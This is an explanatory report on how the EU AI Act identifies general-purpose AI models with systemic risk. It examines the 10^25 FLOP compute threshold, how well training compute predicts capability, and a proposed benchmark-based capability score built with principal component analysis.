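# Benchmarks and capability indicators as complements to compute thresholds for identifying high-impact AI models

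## What are high-impact capabilities, and how does the law look for them?

General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, can do many different kinds of work. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, places some duties on every company that puts such a model on the EU market, and much heavier ones on the companies behind the most capable models. When a developer plans or announces a new model, the regulator must decide whether it belongs in the strictest class, often before outsiders have used it and without an agreed way to measure capability.

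The most common test relies on training compute. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it does well on a large body of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data. For the usual kind of language model, engineers estimate about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, so training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 FLOP. A compute threshold is a level of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies. Compute thresholds are attractive largely because developers can estimate training compute from their own plans before training starts.

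Compute measures an input to a model's training, while a benchmark measures what the trained model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as several hundred mathematics problems with known answers, scored by the share the model gets right. A capability indicator is any measurement taken as evidence of what a model can do, including benchmark scores, indices that combine many scores, and measures such as the length of the tasks a model can finish alone.

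### A definition that moves with the best models

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that equal or surpass the ones "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". It defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to such capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale along the chain of businesses that build on a model. The impact may come from the model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large.

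Under both definitions, a model qualifies by keeping up with the best models of its day, rather than by reaching a fixed level of ability, such as being able to write working malware. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how it interprets and will enforce the Act, the European Commission says it expects the required level to change as capabilities increase. A model that would qualify if released this year might therefore not qualify if released two years later.

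"The most advanced models" could also mean one leader or the best dozen. The guidelines describe a model as being "amongst the most advanced models at the time of notification", which suggests a group, but they don't give its size. It is also unclear whether a model has to match the leaders in every ability or whether one outstanding ability is enough. A model that equals the leaders in biology but trails them badly in everything else would be hard to classify. A benchmark score can classify a model under this definition only after someone has settled both questions and chosen the models to compare it with.

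### Two routes into the class

*Article 51* of the Act sets out two ways a general-purpose model can become a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", the legal name of the strictest class. Under paragraph 1(a), a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". Under paragraph 1(b), the Commission can decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact, either on its own initiative or after a formal warning, called a qualified alert, from the Act's scientific panel.

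Paragraph 2 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. All compute used to improve the model before deployment counts towards this total, including compute for generating synthetic training data and for later fine-tuning. The presumption shifts the burden of proof to the provider, which must rebut it. A model below the threshold may still have high-impact capabilities, and the Commission may still designate it.

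In law, capability is the test and compute is one way of meeting it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a short guide by its research service, likewise says that the Act regulates AI systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability. In practice, the test has so far been mainly compute, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* calls the whole capability route the "compute threshold condition". Article 51 mentions benchmarks but doesn't name one or set a score. The Commission's guidelines note that, until it adopts further rules, a provider must notify it only after crossing the compute threshold or modifying someone else's high-impact model on a large scale, which the FAQ defines as using more than a third of the original training compute.

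This reading is narrower than the Act's wording suggests. Article 52 requires notification whenever a model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a), which concerns capabilities. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP that matched the leading models would meet that condition, but on the Commission's reading its developer would not have to notify the Commission. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. For now, though, the Commission would have to identify such a model itself.

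Article 51(3) provides a way to close the gap. It requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts to change the thresholds and supplement benchmarks and indicators when this is necessary for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. A delegated act is secondary legislation that the Commission writes under a power granted by the Parliament and the Council, the EU's two lawmaking bodies. Without this power, the number would stay fixed while the definition it stands in for changed, so it would match the definition less and less. How to use this power was under debate in 2026.

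The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and amended dozens of articles of the AI Act. It did not change Article 51, Article 52, the designation criteria in Annex XIII or the definitions quoted above, and the consolidated text still contains the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The Omnibus also restated the conditions on delegated acts. The Commission may adopt them for five years from 1 August 2024, and this power renews automatically unless Parliament or Council opposes it. A new act takes effect only if neither body objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. The act can take effect sooner if both declare early that they will not object. Even so, this is a slow way to update a benchmark score when the leading models change several times a year.

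### Notification, rebuttal and designation

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the requirement or learning that it will. The second case matters more in practice because companies allocate computing resources long before a large training run. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate the total compute before the run begins, and to notify it then if the estimate exceeds the threshold. Providers whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring the compute they actually use. In the notification, providers give their estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how they calculated it.

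Along with the notification, a provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk despite exceeding the compute threshold. The obvious argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, and under the guidelines, providers should support this with benchmark results. If the model does not exist yet, the results can be forecasts, for example from scaling analyses, which extrapolate from the scores of smaller models. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the architecture, the training data and techniques, the tools the model will use and the length of text it can handle. It then weighs all this against the model's compute, including how far that exceeds the threshold.

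So far, the formal use of benchmark scores in this procedure is defensive. A provider submits them to show that a model is weaker than one would expect from its compute, which gives the provider a reason to prefer weak results.

Under the guidelines, a provider also cannot escape classification by pointing to safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to control. The provider's duties still apply while the Commission considers its arguments against classification. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it tells the provider, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

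Designation is the route for models that the compute threshold misses. The Commission must take into account seven criteria, which appear in *Annex XIII*, as reproduced by Holistic AI, a compliance company:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute, or substitutes for it such as estimated cost, time or energy use;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, from text and images to biological sequences, and the state-of-the-art thresholds for each;
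- benchmarks and other evaluations of capability, with attention to how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access;
- the number of registered end-users.

Only the fifth of these criteria covers measured performance. The annex does not weight the criteria, and its only numerical cut-off is for business users, so the Commission has wide discretion. It could designate a model of moderate ability that half of Europe's companies rely on, although that decision would be hard to reconcile with a definition that ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities.

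A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new, objective and detailed reasons. A provider whose model entered the class by meeting the compute threshold can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission, but Article 52 has no procedure for reassessing the model later if it falls behind its rivals. The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of the models in the class, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

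### What classification brings

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, with some relief for open-source releases. Providers in the strictest class lose that relief and have further duties, which the European Commission sets out in its FAQ. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse. These risks include harmful manipulation, cybersecurity threats and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

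These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. By late November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Classification errors therefore have practical consequences, because a model the test misses avoids the extra scrutiny, and the developer of a model wrongly included has to pay to comply with duties that were not meant for it.

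### Three claims in one phrase

The standard for judging these tests comes from the Act's recitals, the numbered paragraphs of its preamble, which guide interpretation but create no duties of their own. Recital 111 describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and says that benchmarks and indicators should supplement the threshold. It then says that thresholds, tools and benchmarks "should be strong predictors of generality, its capabilities and associated systemic risk". This standard applies to the compute threshold as well as to benchmarks. The recital does not define "strong", for example by giving a minimum correlation or a maximum error rate.

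The phrase runs together three claims that can be true or false independently of one another.

The claim about **generality** is that a measurement indicates how many distinct tasks a model performs competently. Compute alone cannot establish this. In one of the European Commission's examples, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech is not a general-purpose model. Under the Commission's guidelines, whether a model is general-purpose depends on a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP and a condition on the type of output, with exceptions both ways. The Commission considered it unfeasible to list the tasks a general-purpose model must be able to do, but left open the use of benchmarks for this purpose later.

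The claim about capability is that a measurement indicates how good a model is, including at untested tasks, and how it compares with the leading models. According to the recital, the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only after release, but notification can be due before training begins. At that stage, compute serves as a prediction, and benchmark results can only be forecast. Once the model exists, testers can run the benchmark, but performance on a few hundred questions may not carry over to other tasks.

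The claim about **systemic risk** is that a measurement indicates the potential for serious harm at scale. The recital relies on the premise that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". If the premise holds, a good measure of capability also measures risk to some extent. But the definition in Article 3 also mentions reach, which no test of the model alone can detect. Two models with identical scores pose different risks if one serves fifty laboratories and the other a hundred million people. The recital partly addresses this by letting thresholds and benchmarks take account of how a provider releases a model and how many users it may affect. Testing this claim, unlike the other two, requires a record of what models have done, or helped people do, once they were in use.

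## How well does training compute track what a model can do?

Compute thresholds rest on a regularity that researchers call a scaling law: when developers give a language model more parameters and more training text, its errors in predicting new text shrink along a smooth curve. The measure of error is the loss, which is low when the model assigns a high probability to the words that actually come next. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula that has become the standard example:

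L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss on unseen text, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, because no model can predict text perfectly. The other four letters are constants estimated from many training runs. Two of them, α and β, determine how quickly the loss falls as N and D grow, and both were estimated at about 0.3. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so a developer with ten times the compute can make both about three times larger. Each of the last two terms then shrinks by about 30%, and a further 30% reduction requires another tenfold increase in compute.

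Regulators care about capability and risk, though, and loss is only an indirect measure of them. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, the classic defence of such thresholds, Heim and Koessler (2024) say that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Loss can fall smoothly while a particular ability seems to appear suddenly, and larger models have done worse than smaller ones on a few tasks.

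*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a fuller study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, reports a strong correlation between compute and loss, illustrated with 231 language models. The correlation between compute and average performance over many tasks is weak, though still good enough to help forecast benchmark results. Compute does not reliably predict performance on a single task. Recital 111 calls for strong predictors of capability, but the study finds a strong correlation only with loss.

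### Why regulators use it anyway

Much of Heim and Koessler's case for using training compute is practical, starting with how early the figure is available. Erben and colleagues estimate that one to three weeks before the main training run begins, developers usually know for certain that they will cross a threshold.

Compute is also hard to game. A developer can deliberately lower a model's benchmark score without removing the capability, but training with less compute and the same methods produces a weaker model. Outsiders can also check how much compute was used, at least in principle, because a cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long without seeing the model or its data.

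Finally, compute tracks cost, so a high threshold exempts most small companies and universities. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, counting only chip rental for the final run at an optimistic rate. *Data on AI Models*, a database kept by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, gives a higher figure of tens of millions of dollars for models of the 10^25 class. The protection for small developers weakens over time because the number of operations a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every two years.

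### How to estimate it

Of the six operations per parameter that each training token costs, about two go into the model's prediction and four into working out how to adjust the parameters. Erben and colleagues apply the rule to Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024 with 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

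A more detailed count, which accounts for the longer texts used in part of the training, gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. By the simple formula, Meta passed the EU threshold after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through the run. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, only the active parameters count.

The alternative is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the share of peak speed achieved, typically 20% to 60%. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of peak speed, a cluster of that size would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 18 days.

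When Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models, the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They therefore recommend that developers report both results and that regulators use the geometric mean. The Commission requires two significant figures, which implies more precision than the methods provide. A model estimated at 8 × 10^24 FLOP by one method could easily be estimated at 1.1 × 10^25 by the other, which would put it on the other side of the legal threshold. Errors of this size matter little for models far above the threshold, and the factors that the compute total omits are a larger problem.

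### The same compute buys more each year

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, through better model designs, training methods and data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of two to six each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a factor of about three each year, based on the falling price of running openly available models at a fixed benchmark score, after removing the part due to cheaper hardware. That figure concerns the cost of running models, so it is only indirect evidence about training.

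The effect compounds quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, the first model above the EU threshold, with about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The table shows how much difference three years of progress would make at different rates.

| Yearly efficiency gain | What 10^25 FLOP is worth after three years, in the first year's terms | FLOP needed to match GPT-4 after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^24 |
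| 3× | 2.7 × 10^26 | 7.8 × 10^23 |
| 6× | 2.2 × 10^27 | 9.7 × 10^22 |

Even at the slowest rate, a developer could match GPT-4 and stay well below the threshold. At the fastest rate, training that model would take less than 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose.

These rates are very uncertain. Epoch AI thinks the true gain could be tenfold a year or more, and that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suspects that most of the improvement comes from better data rather than better algorithms. If so, a developer with unusually good data could be well ahead of the average, and an average rate would be a poor guide to what its next model can do.

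The Act compares each model with the most advanced ones, whose developers also benefit from efficiency gains and have mostly used the saved compute for larger training runs. A 2026 model that only matches GPT-4 is no longer close to the most advanced models, so the EU test can miss it without making an error under the Act's definition. The test makes an error when one developer is so much more efficient than the others that it can train one of the most advanced models with less than 10^25 FLOP.

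### Capability added after pretraining

Scaling laws describe pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Smaller stages follow, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pretraining compute, partly because the later stages usually took only about 1% as much. They also cited estimates that improvements made after pretraining can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, but they did not expect these improvements to make a model more capable than larger models several generations ahead.

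Reinforcement learning has made that advice look dated. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. About 20% of R1's training compute was spent after pretraining, a shift that Erben and colleagues say they would not have expected a year earlier. The EU total includes this compute but weights every operation equally, even though the operations spent on reasoning seem to have improved R1 far more than their share would suggest. Erben and colleagues caution that this is a single case.

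Returns from pretraining itself have also become less dependable. Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, three times its figure for GPT-4. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that many people found the model disappointing, but argues that the race to scale up pretraining isn't over. Erben and colleagues write that the correlation between pretraining compute and capability "has weakened".

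Developers can also improve results without further training by letting the finished model do more computation on each question. It can write out a longer chain of reasoning, or produce many answers and select the best. Training totals don't include this extra computation. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that uses these methods, though the figures are illustrative, not measured. Erben and colleagues consider the extra computation outside the scope of a threshold for model developers because it happens downstream, when someone uses the model. That reasoning fits a company that builds on another's model, but it fits less well when the developer itself sells a model designed to think for a long time.

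### Distillation and reuse

Some of a model's capability can come from compute used to train a different model. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". Suppose the teacher took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train and the student takes 5 × 10^24. The student may gain much of the teacher's skill in some areas, even though its own training compute is half the threshold.

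Adding the teacher's compute would close this gap, but that compute is hard to account for. One teacher can supply thousands of students, and the developer of a student often can't find out how much compute the teacher took. UltraFeedback, a dataset that developers use to train models on human-like preferences, contains answers from 17 models, many of them from companies that haven't disclosed their compute. Even the compute used to produce the examples is hard to define, because a developer might generate ten answers or a hundred for each one it keeps.

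Erben and colleagues therefore propose counting only computation that directly updates the final model or produces training material specific to it. They would exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data that other developers could reuse. As they acknowledge, this is hard to reconcile with recital 111, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. Their rule makes compute easier to measure but a worse guide to capability.

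Combining existing models causes a similar problem. If a developer joins ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model, its training compute could be counted as 10^26 FLOP (the sum) or 10^25 FLOP (the largest individual figure). The sum probably overstates what the combined model can do, so Erben and colleagues would use the largest figure. They concede that a developer could exploit this rule to hide compute, but they have seen no evidence that anyone has.

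Reuse probably also helps to explain why catching up takes so much less compute than leading. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tracks the least compute used so far to reach each level of a capability index. On this measure, the compute needed to reach a given level halves every two months. The overall rate depends on subjective weights, and it can hardly hold for long, because after three years matching GPT-4 would take only about 10^20 FLOP, which Meta's 16,384 chips could perform in about 15 seconds. But even at a far lower rate, soon after the leaders passed a fixed compute threshold, followers could match their capabilities while staying below it.

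### Text, video and proteins

The best-established scaling laws concern language models, and a given amount of training compute can correspond to a quite different level of capability in other kinds of model. Epoch AI searched the leading image generators and found none that it believed had exceeded the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Stable Diffusion 3, a well-known one, took less than 10^23. Video generators take more. Meta's Movie Gen was slightly below the EU threshold, and Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 and Veo 3 were probably above it. Epoch AI based this judgment partly on which videos users preferred, because there are no standard benchmarks for video generation.

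Training compute is even harder to use as a guide to capability in biology. Heim and Koessler note that specialised biological tools, such as those that predict the shape of proteins, need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models and depend much more on the quality of their data. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, compared with 10^26 for other models. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether even the lower threshold made sense, because researchers know little about scaling in this field and a great many groups can afford that much compute. Many such tools would fall outside the EU's rules for general-purpose models in any case. The rules would cover a general-purpose model that also handles biological sequences, but its training compute would be a poor guide to how good it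 is at biology.

### Self-reported figures

In practice, regulators depend on developers to report how much compute they used. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that none of the EU, the US and the UK had an independent technical means of verifying these figures or detecting undeclared training runs.

The Commission can ask for documents and compare the two kinds of compute estimate. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a false report, since honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. A developer who understates both consistently would pass this check. Records from cloud companies would be better evidence, but about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and some developers own their chips or have close ties to the company that supplies them.

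Another option is to estimate compute from performance and investigate any model that does unusually well for its declared compute. Epoch AI uses a version of this method when a developer publishes too little information. It fits a curve relating compute to scores on each benchmark, using models with known compute, and then uses the curve to estimate a new model's compute from its scores. In tests on models with known totals, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP but was estimated at 1.5 × 10^25, so the method would have put it in the wrong legal class. An unusually high score may also mean that the developer trained the model efficiently, rather than that it under-reported compute.

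If an analyst infers a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, that model can't be used as evidence that compute predicts benchmark scores. When fewer developers publish their compute, it is therefore harder to test whether the threshold still works.

### Is a rough first filter enough?

The computer scientist Sara Hooker brings many of these problems together in a general case against compute thresholds, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argues that small models increasingly outperform larger ones, that the relation between compute and risk is unstable, and that neither the American nor the European threshold has a clear scientific justification. She also argues that thresholds ignore data quality and work done after training, and that a fixed threshold soon becomes obsolete.

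Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this criticism but dispute the conclusion drawn from it. Heim and Koessler argue that compute should be only an "initial filter", an inexpensive way to decide which models deserve a closer look. Capability tests should then determine what safeguards a developer needs. They point to the EU's Digital Services Act, which uses a simple threshold of 45 million monthly users to select online platforms for risk assessment. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote for the state's governor, similarly treats thresholds as imperfect but necessary. It adds that lawmakers should be able to change both the threshold's value and the metric it uses.

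The reply works better when the filter catches a harmless model than when it misses a dangerous one. Later tests can clear the harmless model, with some wasted effort. The dangerous model is never tested unless the regulator finds it by other means. Erben and colleagues answer that the Commission can still designate such a model, but its training compute would give the Commission no reason to look at it. Most of the failures described above, from distillation to longer reasoning, cause the filter to miss dangerous models.

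### Where to set the number

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it believes exceed 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it thinks are probably below that threshold but might exceed it. It counts separate training runs rather than every version of a model. It labels only nine of the 33 estimates "high-precision". Reports in spring 2026 gave totals as different as 12 and more than 30. The 33 models come from 12 developers, so the lower figure may be a count of developers rather than models.

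Even the count of 33 is out of date, because the newest models on the list are from mid-2025. Epoch AI observed about two new ones a month during 2024. If that pace continued, the total would have reached about 70 by December 2026. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

Erben and colleagues think this is too many models for a regulator to examine properly, and that the older ones probably pose no systemic risk. They recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, reviewing it twice a year, and aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. This aim fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which also shifts as the most advanced models improve, but it means the threshold would not track a fixed level of capability.

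To keep catching models of a given ability, a regulator has to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, but limited staff means it also has to raise the threshold as developers spend more, so that the number of models stays manageable. The compute behind the largest models grows about fivefold a year. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a threshold that started at 10^25 FLOP would after two years have to be 2.5 × 10^26 to keep pace with the largest training runs and 1.1 × 10^24 to keep catching the same capabilities, a gap of more than 200-fold. Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because doing so would sweep in many old models. They would rely on the Commission's power of designation to cover efficient new models.

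A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would not stay selective for long either. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Erben and colleagues also discuss a threshold that adjusts automatically, such as a tenth of the largest known training run. Epoch AI lists that run as xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would put the threshold at about 5 × 10^25. An automatic rule keeps pace with spending, but it makes planning harder for developers and gives the leading companies a reason to be selective about what they disclose. It also misses models that reach the frontier with little compute, which only a measure of capability can detect.

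## How can a set of benchmarks be turned into one capability score?

The EU AI Act calls for benchmarks but names none, so a regulator who wants to measure capability directly has to decide which tests to use, how to combine the results, and what score is high enough. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) proposes an answer to each question. The regulator would test each model on several benchmarks, combine the results into one weighted score, and compare it with the score of a reference model, which the regulator chooses from existing models to set the threshold. Any model that scored at least as high would count as having high-impact capabilities.

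The proposal has no legal force. It appears in the same JRC collection of outside studies as Erben and colleagues' work on compute, and the editors stress that the studies express their authors' opinions, not the Commission's. Hobbhahn and colleagues also leave open whether their method would be suitable for classifying models under Article 51.

### The idea behind the score

The statistical method comes from research on forecasting. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) wanted to predict how language models would perform without training new ones. An ordinary scaling law requires several models of different sizes built with the same recipe, and developers typically release only three to five such models. Researchers can't simply pool models from different developers, because some developers get much better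 performance from each FLOP than others.

Ruan and colleagues got round this by assuming that a few underlying capabilities explain a model's results on all benchmarks. Families of models, such as Meta's Llama 2 series, then differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those capabilities. For model m in family f, the assumption takes the form of two equations:

S_m ≈ θ_f × log(C_m) + ν_f

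B_i,m ≈ γ_i × S_m

C is training compute, S is the model's underlying capability (in the full version, a short list of capabilities) and B_i is its result on benchmark i. The constants θ and ν differ between model families, while γ is the same for every model. Nobody can observe S directly, but the second equation can be used to estimate it from benchmark results, even when a model's developer has not disclosed its compute.

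To test this, Ruan and colleagues collected the results of 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, covering general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English. Within each family, the main capability measure rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. They fitted forecasting formulas to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model (8.4 × 10^22 FLOP) and used these formulas to predict the results of 30 larger models. The capability measures gave better forecasts than training compute did, including on tasks such as three-digit subtraction, where ability had seemed to appear suddenly. They also published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, with reasonable results.

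A single capability score is attractive to a regulator because it reflects efficiency that compute misses. In Ruan and colleagues' data, Microsoft's Phi-2 used about a quarter of the training compute of the smallest Llama 2 model, yet it scored 58% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 44% for the Llama model. This is probably partly because the Phi models learned from synthetic text, and the training total excludes the compute used to generate that text.

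Ruan and colleagues can also convert a capability score into the compute that the Llama 2 family would have needed to reach it. A regulator could use such a conversion to express a capability threshold in FLOP, the unit the law already uses, but Hobbhahn and colleagues do not pursue this idea.

### Principal component analysis

Both teams calculate their scores with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way of summarising a table with many columns. Suppose a table lists 33 models and their scores on two benchmarks. Each model can be plotted as a point, with one score on the horizontal axis and the other on the vertical. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the other, so the points form a long, narrow cloud that rises from left to right. PCA finds the line along which the cloud is most stretched out. This line is the first principal component, and a model's position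 along it is its combined score. The second component runs at right angles to the first and captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. With four benchmarks, the cloud has four dimensions and can't be drawn, but the calculation works in the same way.

A model's position along the line is a weighted sum of its benchmark scores. PCA sets the weights to make this sum vary as much as possible across models. The weights don't account for what capability is or which tests matter for safety. They depend only on the scores in the table, so a different set of models or tests can produce different weights.

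Analysts usually report the share of the total variation that each component explains. That share has to be compared with the right baseline. If four benchmarks were completely unrelated and the analyst had put them on a common scale, each component would explain 25%. If all four were perfectly correlated, the first component would explain 100%. Between these extremes, when every pair of k benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component's share is

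(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

In Ruan and colleagues' data, the first component explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97%. The first gave every benchmark a positive weight, so they interpreted it as general capability. They associated the second with reasoning and the third with programming. Their forecasts used all three components, which predicted more reliably than one or two did. Hobbhahn and colleagues keep only the first because a legal threshold needs a single number.

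### Which benchmarks to include

Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest five criteria for choosing benchmarks. They would let the regulator, perhaps advised by an expert group, make the final decision on most of them.

- **Acceptance.** Researchers and companies should already use the benchmark. One possible sign is more than 100 citations, though the authors admit that such indicators are arbitrary and open to cherry-picking.
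- **Generality.** The benchmark should measure general capabilities or add a skill that the others don't cover.
- **Room at the top.** A benchmark counts as saturated, and drops out, when the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum score.
- **Public availability.** Providers who test their own models need access to all the questions, although the regulator could keep hidden versions to check for cheating.
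- **Cost.** As a rough guide, a test is too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days. The regulator can then specify a smaller sample of its tasks.

The saturation rule is lenient. The programming benchmark HumanEval passes with top three scores of 97.0%, 95.1% and 93.9% in Hobbhahn and colleagues' data, although they write that it may no longer separate the leading models. Wrong answer keys can also make a perfect score impossible, in which case the benchmark stops being informative well before the rule removes it. For this reason, Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the regulator set a lower ceiling.

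Their proposed basket contains six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Answer academic questions with ten options each | One run |
| GPQA-diamond | Answer 198 very hard science questions with four options each | Average of three runs |
| MATH-level-5 | Solve problems from the hardest of five levels | Average of three runs |
| HumanEval | Write 164 short Python programs | Average of three runs |
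| SWE-bench Verified | Fix faults in real software (50 of the 500 tasks) | Work as an agent with tools |
| MLE-bench | Build machine-learning systems (a reduced "lite" set) | Work as an agent with tools |

GPQA-diamond carries the most weight per percentage point in the worked example below. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the benchmark's 198 questions are the hardest of 448 written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. A question qualified for this subset only if two independent experts answered it correctly and most skilled non-experts got it wrong. On the full set, experts scored 65%, and non-experts scored 34% with web access and more than half an hour per question. Random guessing would score 25%.

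For the first four benchmarks, the model should reason in writing before it answers, receive no worked examples, and run at a fixed level of randomness. For the last two, it should work as an agent, taking a series of actions by itself, with tools for running commands and Python code and for editing files. Hobbhahn and colleagues want to compare models with one another rather than find the limit of what each can do, so they don't ask for the best possible set-up.

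### From benchmark results to a score

The regulator would keep a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, covering models of widely different ability. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Standardise each column: subtract the benchmark's average and divide by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the models' scores are spread. This puts benchmarks with different scales on an equal footing.
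2. Run PCA on the standardised table and keep the weights of the first component.
3. Calculate each model's score by multiplying its standardised results by those weights and adding them up.
4. Compare the total with that of the reference model.

In symbols, a model with result x_i on benchmark i scores

Score = Σ p_i × (x_i − m_i) / s_i

where m_i is the benchmark's average, s_i its standard deviation and p_i its weight in the first component. Once the regulator has fixed these three values for each benchmark, the formula reduces to a simple sum. Hobbhahn and colleagues demonstrated it with 33 models and the first four benchmarks in the basket, filling a small number of gaps in the table with estimates. If M is a model's result on MMLU-Pro, G on GPQA-diamond, L on MATH-level-5 and H on HumanEval, all written as fractions (73.5% is 0.735), their formula is:

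Score = 2.60 × M + 3.27 × G + 2.30 × L + 1.98 × H − 5.25

The constant at the end sets the average model's score to zero, so a positive score means only that a model is better than the average of these 33 models.

One percentage point on GPQA-diamond counts about 1.65 times as much as one on HumanEval. Standardising the scores accounts for almost all of this difference. The four benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component (26%, 25%, 25% and 23% of the total), but the models' scores vary less on GPQA-diamond, so each point there is larger relative to the spread between models. The published weights imply a standard deviation of about 15 points on GPQA-diamond and 24 on HumanEval.

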